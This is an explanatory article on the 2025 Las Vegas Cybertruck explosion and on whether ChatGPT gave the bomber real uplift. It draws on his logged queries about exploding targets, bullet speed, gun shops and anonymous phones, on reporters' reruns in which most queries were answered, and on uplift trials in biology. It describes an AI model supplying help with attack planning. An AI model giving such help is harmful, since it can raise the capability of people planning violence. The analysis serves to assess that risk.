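# The January 2025 Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion and the dispute over ChatGPT's role

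## The explosion and the physical evidence

On the morning of 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck electric pickup exploded at the entrance of the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver was Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old Green Beret (US Army Special Forces soldier). He shot himself just before the blast, and nobody else died. Six days later, Sheriff Kevin McMahill of the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department announced that Livelsberger had used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT while planning the attack.

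The announcement raised the question of whether the chatbot had made any difference. People who study AI risk call such a difference uplift, meaning the extra ability to cause harm that a tool gives someone. The wreck of the truck helps answer the question, because if part of the plan never worked, advice about that part cannot have made the explosion worse.

### From Denver to the hotel

Police reconstructed the preceding days from the truck's stops at Tesla charging stations and from a journal on Livelsberger's phone, which he had titled "surveillance log". They presented the charging stops at a briefing on 2 January. *Officials Hold Briefing on Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion* (2025) is CNN's transcript of that briefing. Police disclosed the journal at a second briefing on 7 January, and *Investigators* (2025), from the local television station KTNV, gives the fullest account of it.

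Livelsberger wrote in his journal that he bought two guns on 27 December 2024, but federal agents who traced the guns dated the purchase to 30 December. On 28 December he picked up the Cybertruck in Denver. He had rented it through Turo, an app for renting cars from private owners. He had first booked it for 30 December but moved the booking earlier, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents. Also on 28 December, he bought exploding targets, which are sold for shooting and explode when a bullet hits them. Tannerite is the best-known brand. He bought camping gear and camping fuel on 29 December.

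Livelsberger charged the truck at Monument, Colorado, on 30 December and at four places in southern Colorado and New Mexico on 31 December. In his entry for 31 December, he wrote of "reaching a decision point" and committing to the Grand Canyon, where he meant to carry out the attack at the glass skywalk. Investigators do not know why he changed his target to the Trump hotel.

On 1 January he charged the truck three times in Arizona, and cameras recorded it in Las Vegas at 7:29 a.m. He drove into the hotel's valet area, left, and spent about an hour on and around Las Vegas Boulevard, part of it in a business's parking lot. Police obtained video of him pouring racing fuel into the back of the truck in a parking lot, and fuel dripped from the truck all the way to the hotel. At 8:39 a.m. he was driving north towards the hotel for the second time. The truck exploded within 17 seconds of reaching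 the valet area.

Seven people suffered minor injuries and the hotel was virtually undamaged, according to Fortune (2025) and MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025). Las Vegas police published a 78-page after-action report on 3 November 2025, and coverage of it gives different injury counts, a discrepancy nobody has publicly explained. Bussey's *Questions grow about soldier’s Tesla Cybertruck attack at Trump Las Vegas hotel* (2025) and The Black Vault give six, while the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025) gives seven.

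### What the truck carried and what went off

The most specific statements about the device come from Kenny Cooper, a senior agent at the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which helped examine the debris. On 2 January Cooper described a load of ordinary retail goods: consumer-grade fireworks, camping fuel, racing fuel, and exploding targets that "can be purchased at any sporting goods store". By the second briefing investigators had also found evidence that Livelsberger had bought a large amount of birdshot (small shotgun pellets) and put it in the truck.

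Cooper said that most of the material in the truck was there as fuel, which suggests a fuel-air explosion, the rapid burning of fuel vapour mixed with air. This is weaker than the detonation of a high explosive, in which the reaction moves through the material faster than sound and produces a shock wave. Burning vapour mostly produces a fireball and a push of hot gas. The scene fits a fuel-air explosion fairly well. Investigators who reviewed the video frame by frame saw the racing fuel ignite first. The blast blew off the truck's windows and back area, but Sheriff McMahill said that its sides had no evident damage and that the hotel's glass doors had not broken. He said the explosion "sort of vented out and up".

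The truck's own role in this is uncertain. In remarks published in the Daily Herald, Karl Brauer, an analyst at the car-sales site iSeeCars, said the event was closer to a bonfire than an explosion and doubted that the Cybertruck's strength was the reason the blast went upward. His judgement carries limited weight because he was commenting on videos and is not a blast investigator, but it agrees with what ATF and the police found at the scene.

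The exploding targets were the most important item in the truck, because they were the strongest explosive Livelsberger is known to have bought and because some of his questions to ChatGPT were about them. Assistant Sheriff Dori Koren said on 7 January that financial records and the journal confirmed the purchase, and that laboratory tests had found the ingredients of such targets. Livelsberger thought he was buying Tannerite but bought another product of the same general type.

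No investigator is on record as saying that the targets exploded. Koren called them "one type of explosives that he had", without saying that they went off. The laboratory result does not settle the question, because traces of the ingredients could remain whether the targets exploded, burned in the fire or broke open. The closest thing to a claim that they exploded is in KTNV's report, which cites ATF's analysis for a minimum weight of explosive that "was detonated in the vehicle". But MPR News, reporting on the same briefing, gives nearly the same figure for the pyrotechnic material loaded into the truck, and KTNV uses the figure that way elsewhere in its article, so it appears to be the weight of the cargo. Even if that much material did detonate, the figure covers explosive material in general, not the targets specifically.

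There is also direct evidence that part of the load did not explode. McMahill said on 2 January that searchers had found a number of unexploded pieces in the vehicle. Tom's Hardware, a computing news site, reported that ATF said on 7 January that not all the explosives had gone off. McMahill and ATF did not identify the unexploded items in these statements.

Investigators also did not establish what lit the fuel. At the second briefing, Cooper listed several possible causes and said that none could be "confirmed or eliminated". One was the muzzle flash from the gun Livelsberger used on himself, which CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* and other outlets presented most prominently. Others were a flame he lit before he fired, a hobby fuse that ran from the front of the vehicle to the back, and an electrical short in the truck.

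The muzzle-flash explanation is different from the idea that Livelsberger set off the exploding targets by shooting them. A muzzle flash is a brief flame that could ignite vapour in the air, while exploding targets are made to go off when a bullet hits them. Police recovered three spent casings and offered them as evidence of the suicide. KTNV's account of the briefing contains no claim that he fired into the cargo.

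Video from inside the cab might have resolved this, but police had none. Tesla told them that the cabin camera records only when the truck is driving itself, and does not save the footage. The Black Vault, summarising the after-action report, reported instead that someone had switched the internal cameras off by hand before the explosion. A damaged USB drive from the truck yielded partial videos, and a data chip that Tesla helped to recover held only mechanical data.

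### A weak bomb from a trained soldier

Cooper said on 7 January that the result of the explosion "could be much greater". It is unclear why it was not. Livelsberger may have limited the blast deliberately, or the stronger materials may have failed to explode, and his background makes it harder to tell which.

Livelsberger was a master sergeant with about nineteen years in the Army, including two deployments to Afghanistan. McMahill described him as an operations sergeant in the 10th Special Forces Group, on approved leave from a posting in Germany. He had not held a formal job as an explosives specialist, but he had been a senior member of a Special Forces team, where soldiers learn to build and use explosives. An uncle told The Independent, a British newspaper, that Livelsberger was skilled with explosives and could have used something better than propane tanks and camping fuel. Several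 Special Forces soldiers told The New York Times that with his training he could have built the bomb differently and done far more harm if he had wanted to. Cooper said on 2 January that the sophistication of the device was "not what we would expect" from someone with such military experience.

These remarks show that he was capable of doing more damage, but they are much weaker evidence that he chose not to. The uncle and the soldiers had not examined the truck, and a capable person can still do a hurried or careless job. Livelsberger bought most of what he is known to have bought within a few days, while his marriage was breaking up. He also wrote that he had been drinking and "super high on weed", a claim police had not confirmed when they disclosed it.

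In notes on his phone, he called the explosion a "wake up call" for a country he thought was heading for collapse, denied that it was terrorism, and said he needed to "cleanse" his mind of the comrades he had lost and the lives he had taken. In a longer document, according to Koren, he wrote that he did not intend to kill anyone besides himself. The FBI said he probably had post-traumatic stress disorder, and that family problems and personal grievances may have contributed.

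Cooper, the ATF agent, cited the birdshot as evidence against that. Packing pellets around explosives is a way to injure people, and he read it as "an attempt to weaponize the device" beyond its blast and fire. Sheriff McMahill also leaned towards the view that the device had failed, telling reporters the day after the explosion that it had probably not gone off "as well as he was expecting". This was an early impression, given before investigators had opened the phone. The birdshot is better evidence because it concerns what the driver put in the truck, and it fits badly with a device meant purely as a spectacle.

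Livelsberger bought the exploding targets and camping fuel before the journal entry in which he committed to the Grand Canyon, and so before any recorded decision to go to the Trump hotel. Police said that the longer document reflected a "constant evolution" of his plans. The truck's contents may therefore reflect an intention he had dropped by the time he parked at the hotel, in which case the pellets would be poor evidence of what he wanted that morning. On the public record, a partial failure of the device still seems somewhat likelier than deliberate restraint, because unexploded material and birdshot are both hard to reconcile with a carefully limited display, though this is not a strong conclusion.

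### The after-action report and the classified manifesto

The Las Vegas police after-action report mainly examines the department's own performance. Its nine recommendations cover topics such as communication between agencies, staffing, and the danger to officers from burning electric-vehicle batteries. The report describes the attack as a premeditated bombing with the potential to cause "mass casualties and extensive structural damage", but Bussey noted that it does not call the attack terrorism. It concludes that Livelsberger acted alone, after an investigation that involved 62 search warrants.

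According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, the police report says Livelsberger used generative artificial intelligence to help plan the attack, as McMahill had announced ten months earlier. The Black Vault reported that the department's digital forensics laboratory extracted his chat history, internet searches, encrypted notes and the manifesto from one of two iPhones in the truck. These accounts of the report don't connect any ChatGPT reply to how the device behaved. The phrase about mass casualties doesn't either, because it describes what the assembled materials might have done, regardless of where the idea of assembling them came from.

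Livelsberger's manifesto was a six-page document on his phone. On 7 January 2025 McMahill released only excerpts, saying that some of the material might be classified and that federal partners were reviewing it. According to the after-action report, the Defense Department classified the document on 9 January, which ended the police department's investigation and gave federal authorities full control of the case. McMahill had planned to discuss the document at a news conference but could not. The report does not explain what in the text required secrecy.

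Livelsberger had also emailed a retired Army intelligence officer with claims about secret aircraft and the cover-up of civilian deaths in Afghanistan. A podcast made the email public on 3 January, and the FBI confirmed that he wrote it. The Defense Department has not said whether it overlaps with the classified document. The email is about military secrets, and police had displayed some of his ChatGPT queries before the document was classified, so there is no particular reason to think the chatbot had anything to do with the classification order.

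The handover nevertheless limits what outsiders can learn about the chatbot. Cooper's briefing on 7 January, two days before local authorities handed over the case, left open questions about the ignition and the unexploded material. The published accounts of the after-action report do not answer them. In early January, police were also still trying to get into a second phone and a laptop, and the public has not seen any further searches or chats they held.

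## The chat records, the public statements and reporters' tests

Las Vegas police have made only part of Livelsberger's chats with ChatGPT public. At the briefing on 7 January 2025, they showed slides of the questions he typed but not the chatbot's replies. Officials, OpenAI and reporters then described ChatGPT's part in the attack to a public that had not seen those replies.

### The queries of 27 December

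Livelsberger typed the queries on 27 December 2024, the day before he picked up the truck and bought the exploding targets. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) also places them on the day before he rented the Cybertruck, and *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a 2026 New York Times article reprinted by The Star, places them five days before the explosion, which is also 27 December.

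He asked where to buy explosives, how much Tannerite he could legally buy in Colorado and Arizona, and whether certain guns could set it off, according to The Gazette's *Green Beret who died in Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion used generative AI* (2025). He also asked how fast certain rounds of ammunition travel and whether a bullet would be fast enough to ignite the explosives. KTNV lists other questions about how much explosive he would need and how fireworks compare with TNT.

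Livelsberger also asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona and where he could get supplies on the way from Colorado to Nevada. CPR News' *Colorado man who blew up Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used AI* (2025) quotes one query as "what is the largest gun store in Denver".

He also asked about phones he could activate without giving personal details. KTNV reported this as a query about buying a gun anonymously, but CBS News and *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used AI*, a CNN report by Tucker, described it as a query about a phone. The Star quotes the query as "What phones do not require personal information for activation", so KTNV's version is probably a mistake.

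In the queries that reporters have described, Livelsberger never asked how to assemble a device. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*, he wrote the queries on the slides in simple English and used none of the usual "jailbreak" wording, which people use to get a chatbot to ignore its maker's rules.

Tom's Hardware counted at least 17 queries within one hour, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal based its reporting on 22, which is consistent with that minimum. The real total may be higher, because Information Age's *ChatGPT used to plan Vegas Cybertruck blast* reported that police had shared only some of the requests. The one-hour span is less certain, because Tom's Hardware gives no source for it and KTNV describes the queries as coming "through the course of his planning".

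Police got the queries from Livelsberger's phone, according to the Gazette, whose account agrees with the after-action report. OpenAI also gave police chat logs. After police named Livelsberger as the driver, an investigator at the company checked whether he had used ChatGPT, according to The Star. A ChatGPT history normally keeps each reply beneath its query, so police and OpenAI have probably had the replies since January 2025.

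### The press conference of 7 January

Sheriff McMahill told reporters that police had "clear evidence" that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to "help plan his attack", according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025). The queries are enough to support that statement, since he used them to research materials, laws and shops just before he went shopping.

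McMahill then said it was "the first incident that I'm aware of on U.S. soil" in which ChatGPT had helped "an individual build a particular device", and called it "a concerning moment". "Build" goes further than the published queries, which are about what to buy and how to set it off. Tucker's longer version of the quotation continues with "to learn information all across the country as they're moving forward". That part is closer to the slides, because several queries were about shops and laws along Livelsberger's route.

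The sheriff limited the claim to cases he knew of, but the Star's article quotes officials as saying, without that qualification, that nobody had used ChatGPT to build a bomb in the United States before.

It is harder to establish whether McMahill called ChatGPT a "game-changer". MPR News and ABC News both attribute the term to him without quoting the full sentence. CPR News, which photographed the briefing, has a longer quotation in which he says police knew "AI was going to change the game at some point or another". That remark is weaker and about AI in general, but a reporter could have shortened it to "game-changer".

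He probably used both phrases. CBS News and Tucker give them side by side, and Townhall's *Police Detail How Cybertruck Driver Planned Explosion and Potential Motives* (2025) quotes a full sentence: "I think the ChatGPT was a game changer for us here." Townhall, a conservative opinion site, appears to be the only outlet to print the sentence, and its article misspells Koren's name as "Cohen", so it is an imperfect source. Still, "the ChatGPT" reads like transcribed speech and is an odd phrase for a writer to invent.

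If Townhall quoted McMahill correctly, he was probably talking about what the case meant for the police. Information Age reported his remark that way, saying he had called it a game-changer for authorities. He also told reporters that the case was "instructive" for other law enforcement agencies. But "for us here" could also mean "in this case". On either reading, he did not say that Livelsberger would have failed without the chatbot.

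Assistant Sheriff Dori Koren took reporters through the queries. Tom's Hardware made a much stronger claim, that Koren had confirmed ChatGPT was "instrumental in making the blast plan work". Its article also says the chatbot told Livelsberger how fast a bullet would have to travel to set off the explosive he had chosen. The article does not quote Koren saying either thing.

Koren's quoted words in ABC News' account are more limited. He said that Livelsberger was "trying to figure out the amount of explosives needed" and called the speed of the bullet an "important component" of Livelsberger's inquiries, which were aimed at "determining whether that would ignite the explosives". Koren was describing what Livelsberger wanted to know, but Tom's Hardware may have taken "important component" as a comment on what ChatGPT told him.

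Tucker reported that authorities did not say what answers ChatGPT gave, which also conflicts with the Tom's Hardware version. Unless a recording shows Koren saying something stronger, "instrumental" is best treated as the reporter's own word. Even if ChatGPT gave Livelsberger a figure for bullet speed, the figure may have had no effect on the explosion, because no investigator has said that a bullet set off the targets.

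### OpenAI's statement and the missing replies

After the press conference, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that ChatGPT had responded with "information already publicly available on the internet" and had "provided warnings against harmful or illegal activities", and that the company was working with law enforcement. The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025) prints her statement in full.

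She also said that OpenAI designs its models to refuse harmful instructions. She did not say that ChatGPT had refused any of Livelsberger's queries, and she in effect acknowledged that it had answered at least some of them when she said it "responded with information".

The New York Times' later account of the logs supports the claim that OpenAI was helping the police. Anyone can partly check the claim about public information by looking up the subjects Livelsberger asked about. But finding public answers to his queries doesn't rule out that ChatGPT added something harder to find, such as a calculation or a comparison fitted to his plan.

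Nobody outside the investigation and OpenAI can check the company's claim about warnings, because the slides contained none of ChatGPT's replies, despite the word "logs" in The Verge's headline. ChatGPT might have added routine advice about handling exploding targets safely, which a hobby shooter would also have received. Or it might have told Livelsberger that what he seemed to be planning was dangerous or illegal, and then answered him anyway. Both would fit OpenAI's statement, but the second would be considerably more embarrassing for the company. OpenAI had presumably read the replies before it described them, but it also had an interest in describing them favourably.

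Some journalists wrote as though the content of the replies were known. Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that the information ChatGPT gave Livelsberger came from the internet, but acknowledged in the same paragraph that what it had provided was unknown. The Star's article describes ChatGPT as not astute enough to recognise that it was "assisting a suicide bomber", but doesn't quote any of the assistance.

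Nobody appears to have published any of ChatGPT's replies since. The Black Vault's *Las Vegas Police Release Full Report on Cybertruck Explosion* and the Las Vegas Review-Journal both cover the after-action report but do not describe any replies. The 2026 New York Times article quotes a query from the logs but no replies. A criminal trial might have made the full exchange public, but Livelsberger is dead, and Tucker reported that McMahill did not expect anyone else to face prosecution. The federal takeover of the case also makes a release by the Las Vegas police less likely.

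### Reporters' reruns

Lacking ChatGPT's replies to Livelsberger, two news outlets typed his queries into it themselves. The Verge did so about a week after the explosion and reported that the queries still worked, that the information did not seem to be restricted, and that most search methods would turn it up. This gives OpenAI's claim about public information some outside support, but it is fairly weak because the article does not specify how many queries The Verge tried, quote any of the results, or describe a search for the same material by other means.

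The Las Vegas Review-Journal published a more detailed test in an article last updated on 13 January. In less than eight minutes, its reporter put 22 queries to ChatGPT and got in-depth answers to 21. ChatGPT refused one query, about what ammunition would make sure the explosives went off, and cited a violation of its usage policies.

The newspaper's 22 queries took eight minutes, or roughly 20 seconds each, which measures how quickly ChatGPT produces text. The newspaper did not time anyone looking for the same answers with a search engine, so its test cannot show how much time the chatbot saved Livelsberger. It also did not report whether an expert had checked the answers. Long, detailed answers can still be wrong, which would make them of little use to someone planning an explosion.

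One reason the replies in these tests could differ from the ones Livelsberger received is that ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random from the likely continuations of a text, so the same query can produce different replies. It may answer a query close to the edge of OpenAI's rules one time and refuse it the next. The Review-Journal reported only one result for each query, which is too few to tell a firm rule from a chance refusal.

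OpenAI also adjusts ChatGPT's models and safeguards, and users often cannot tell when it does. Up to seventeen days passed between Livelsberger's chats and the Review-Journal's article. In that time, OpenAI learned that he had used ChatGPT, and police displayed his queries on television. OpenAI therefore had time and a reason to make ChatGPT more cautious about these subjects. Neither outlet reported which version of the model it had used, and the version Livelsberger used is not public.

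ChatGPT's replies also depend on earlier messages in the chat, and some of Livelsberger's queries make no sense without them. One was "What pistol could set it off", where "it" refers to something he had already mentioned. If the slides left out some queries, or if the reporters typed them in a different order or in separate chats, their tests gave the model different context from Livelsberger's chat. A long run of queries about guns and explosives could make a refusal more likely than any one of them would alone, but an innocent-looking start could lead the model to treat later queries as coming from a hobbyist.

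Despite these problems, the 21 answers are reasonable evidence of how ChatGPT responded to Livelsberger in December. After the attack, OpenAI had good reason to tighten its safeguards on this subject and little reason to loosen them. If ChatGPT still answered nearly all of the queries in January, it had probably answered most of them for him. OpenAI's statement that the chatbot "responded with information" is consistent with this.

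The refusal is much harder to interpret. ChatGPT may have refused Livelsberger's ammunition query too, it may have answered him and become stricter afterwards, or the refusal may have been chance. Which of these happened matters because the query was close in subject to the bullet-speed information that Tom's Hardware believed ChatGPT had supplied. But a refusal in December would not have kept Livelsberger from getting any information on the subject, because he asked several overlapping questions about guns and ammunition, and ChatGPT answered the others in the newspaper's test.

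Neither outlet reported whether the new replies came with warnings, though a reporter could easily have noted this. The reruns therefore provide no evidence for or against OpenAI's claim about warnings.

The Review-Journal also does not clearly separate its test from the original chats. In a passage on whether ChatGPT should have answered, it says the chatbot gave Livelsberger lists of guns that could ignite explosive materials. Police had not released any such list, so the description probably comes from the newspaper's own rerun. ChatGPT may well have given Livelsberger something similar, but the article reports this as fact rather than as a likely guess.

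## Whether ChatGPT made a difference

News coverage of the Las Vegas explosion did not separate four claims: that Livelsberger used ChatGPT, that it gave him usable answers, that he acted on those answers, and that the attack was more likely or more harmful as a result. Only the last is a claim about uplift, and it does not follow from the others. Someone who follows a chatbot's correct directions to a shop might have found it just as easily with a map.

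### The evidence for each claim

The queries from Livelsberger's phone show that he used ChatGPT. He very probably got usable answers, based on OpenAI's statement and the Las Vegas Review-Journal's rerun of the queries, though no expert has publicly checked the answers' accuracy.

There is less evidence that he acted on the answers. He asked about exploding targets and gun shops on 27 December and bought the targets the next day, so the timing is consistent with that. But police have not said that he went to a shop ChatGPT named, or that he chose a product or an amount because of a reply. One of his queries uses the brand name Tannerite. Either he had the product in mind before he opened the chat, and ChatGPT did not give him the idea, or an earlier reply had mentioned it. The full log would probably show whether an earlier reply did.

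Uplift is harder still to establish, because it depends on what Livelsberger would have done without the chatbot. The Black Vault reported that police extracted his internet searches along with his chats. Those searches might show that he found the same information elsewhere, or that he tried and failed to. Police have not described them, so the dispute about uplift has mostly been about what is likely.

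The US Department of Homeland Security raised the possibility in 2024 that extremists would use AI to help plan attacks, in warnings that the technology magazine WIRED published after the explosion. The warnings make Livelsberger's use of ChatGPT less surprising, but they are little evidence of how much it helped him.

### Public information and easier access

People who think ChatGPT made almost no difference can argue that the information was public, that a Green Beret needed little help, and that the explosion was weak. Most of the published argument is about the first point.

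Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University who studies how societies handle new technologies, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that there was "nothing there that he couldn't have found elsewhere". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, similarly wrote in *AI #99* (2025) that Livelsberger had basically used ChatGPT in place of Google, and that it had made his life "modestly easier, nothing more". Both men had only seen the queries, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT had added anything of its own.

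David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, agreed that the worry is old and said people could have asked the same question about public libraries decades ago. But he said a chatbot differs from a search engine because it finds the relevant passage for users, who would otherwise have to sort through results and read documents themselves. Lazzaro similarly wrote in Fortune that "friction", the technology industry's word for the effort a task requires, can be useful when it stands between a person and something dangerous.

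ChatGPT can't have saved Livelsberger much effort on several of his queries, since a search engine will find a large gun store in Denver or Arizona's law on fireworks almost at once. It may have helped more with his query about which pistol could set off the targets, because the answer combines facts about the product with facts about guns. But companies sell these targets for shooting, so hobby shooters have every reason to discuss the subject openly. ChatGPT may have saved him an hour or an evening of reading, but nobody has measured the difference.

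Ryan Brobst, a military analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks savings of this kind matter more than AI companies assume. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published by Breaking Defense in September 2026, he argued that people are more likely to use information when it is easier to get, even if it is also available elsewhere. He added that many terrorist attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, which better information can correct. He compared the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, with the Boston Marathon bombing, which he says killed five, and attributed much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics.

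The comparison supports only part of Brobst's case. Knowledge evidently made the Oklahoma City bombing deadlier, but by his own account the bombers got it from military training, weapons manuals and a novel, decades before chatbots existed. Brobst also cites the Las Vegas explosion and a 2026 school shooting in Canada as early signs of the danger. In both cases he reports that the attacker consulted ChatGPT, which doesn't show that it made the attacker more capable of causing harm.

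Easier access to information would have made the Las Vegas attack likelier only if Livelsberger would otherwise have been put off by the extra searching. That seems improbable, since he spent several days collecting materials and then drove them from Colorado to Nevada, though small obstacles do sometimes stop people who are acting in haste. Brobst's argument is much stronger when applied to many would-be attackers, some of whom will be less determined, so ChatGPT could make some attacks likelier even if it made almost no difference in Las Vegas. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion in its work on the Islamic State. It concluded that AI makes the likelier kinds of misuse only moderately more severe, but that small gains in efficiency can compound over time.

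Mowshowitz accepts part of this. When one commentator responded to the Las Vegas news by writing that regulating technology would not stop bad actors, Mowshowitz thought the argument tried "to prove too much". He wrote that making life harder for attackers does reduce the expected harm, although the burden on everyone else is usually too great.

### A trained soldier and a weak explosion

Given his training, Livelsberger probably needed little help with explosives, but he did ask for it. People often ask about things they half know, so the queries do not prove that he was ignorant, but they do suggest that he wanted to fill or check some gap. Military training also would not have taught him many of the things he asked about, such as the legal limit on buying Tannerite in Colorado or which phones he could activate without personal details. For those queries, the argument that ChatGPT made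 no difference depends on the information being public.

A novice might have gained more from the same replies. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian argued roughly this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They wrote that much of the information attackers want is already online, and that the main change is that AI can organise it faster and fit it to the person asking. They predicted a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers but no dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks, because AI can't remove the stress, inexperience and bad logistics that cause many attacks to fail.

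The least skilled people may not gain the most, though. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of research on AI and biological weapons, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. According to the review, experts in a field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If the same pattern holds for explosives, a soldier with some relevant training could still have benefited from ChatGPT, though probably more through convenience than new ability.

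The weak explosion is the least useful of the three points. It does not show that ChatGPT's help was useless, because without it the attack might have been weaker still or might not have happened. ChatGPT could also have helped with something that went well, such as finding a shop. It could also have given wrong advice, which might have made the explosion smaller.

News reports don't mention any ChatGPT queries from Matthew Livelsberger about fuel, the part of his plan that clearly worked. He did ask about exploding targets, but no investigator has confirmed that those in the truck exploded. Police released only some of the chats, so this doesn't rule out that ChatGPT helped him, but it is better evidence for a small effect than the weakness of the blast alone.

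### Whether ChatGPT should have answered

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised an objection that applies even if ChatGPT made no difference to the attack. She told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the material Livelsberger got seemed like something "you want the model to just shut down". If OpenAI does not want ChatGPT to give out dangerous information and it does so anyway, she said, that is bad in itself, because it suggests that the company's controls are inadequate. The same controls are supposed to stop ChatGPT from giving out dangerous information that is truly hard to find. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Lazzaro that techniques for keeping such systems safe are still "too limited and brittle".

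Pierson's argument works only if ChatGPT should have refused these queries. OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its services to develop weapons or to harm oneself or others, which covers what Livelsberger was doing. But hunters and hobby shooters ask many of the same questions for lawful reasons, and ChatGPT would have to refuse them too unless it could tell the difference. Mowshowitz said he would not want it to refuse such questions, although he thought a better chatbot might notice what the person was planning and try to talk them out of it. The one refusal in the newspaper's rerun fits Pierson's view somewhat better, because it suggests OpenAI had restricted some requests close to these subjects.

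Mowshowitz also suggested that the help would no longer have been acceptable if the device had not been a conventional one, or if the chatbot had more actively helped to engineer a more effective device. Maynard similarly said he would worry if ChatGPT had supplied hard-to-get information about building a biological weapon. Both men therefore judge the replies by how much they added and how much harm could follow. Pierson disagrees with that standard, and better evidence on uplift would not settle the disagreement.

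Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the newspaper that "ChatGPT is a tool" and that anxiety about it was drawing attention away from the harder question of why Livelsberger did what he did. She is probably right that his motives explain more about the attack than his choice of software does. But police and the FBI were already investigating those motives, and identifying them would not settle which queries AI companies' chatbots should refuse.

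### The Palm Springs bombing

The Las Vegas explosion can be compared with the car bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs on 17 May 2025. Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off the bomb, killing himself and injuring others. The blast gutted the clinic, and officials said it might be the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*). Federal prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying chemicals for the bomb.

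The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarises the affidavit, which cites records from an AI chat application. The records show that Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions in January 2025, three days before Park came to stay with him. The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) quotes Bartkus's queries and one of the chatbot's replies. The public therefore has direct evidence that a chatbot answered Bartkus, but no such evidence for Livelsberger.

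It is no easier to tell what effect that answer had. According to the affidavit, Park shipped Bartkus large quantities of an explosive ingredient, stayed at his house for two weeks and ran experiments with him in a garage. The chat came just before those experiments, so Bartkus may well have tested what he had read. But Ding and colleagues reported that purchases of chemicals went back to October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the allegations are true, Park's supplies and help with testing are a more obvious explanation for the size of the bomb than the chatbot is.

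The November 2025 bombing in Delhi raises a similar problem. CSIS cites a report that Indian investigators accuse the main suspect of using both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. ChatGPT may have added little if he could learn this from videos, but a lot if the videos left gaps. A list of the sources an attacker used doesn't show which was the case.

### Trials with novices

Researchers can avoid this problem with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use AI. The two groups should then be alike in other respects, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI. The published trials are mostly about biology, because governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help people make biological weapons. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, wrote that by early 2025 an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of virology experts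 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to carry out laboratory work successfully.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had objectives but no instructions or teaching, and had to work out which materials to use. The researchers arranged for the chatbots to run without the usual safety filters.

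The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. On one of those tasks, growing human cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (success less likely with AI) to 2.62.

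The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect on novices doing this kind of work, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculated that, because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants may also have used the chatbots badly. They had four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

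The result was very different for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. There were 57 participants, and only the 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds were randomly assigned to a condition, while the other ten alternated between working with AI and without it. Even so, the effect is too large to dismiss. Despite the safeguards in place, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

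Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, because the studies measure different things. Even so, the two results suggest that chatbots help much more with finding and analysing information than with physical work.

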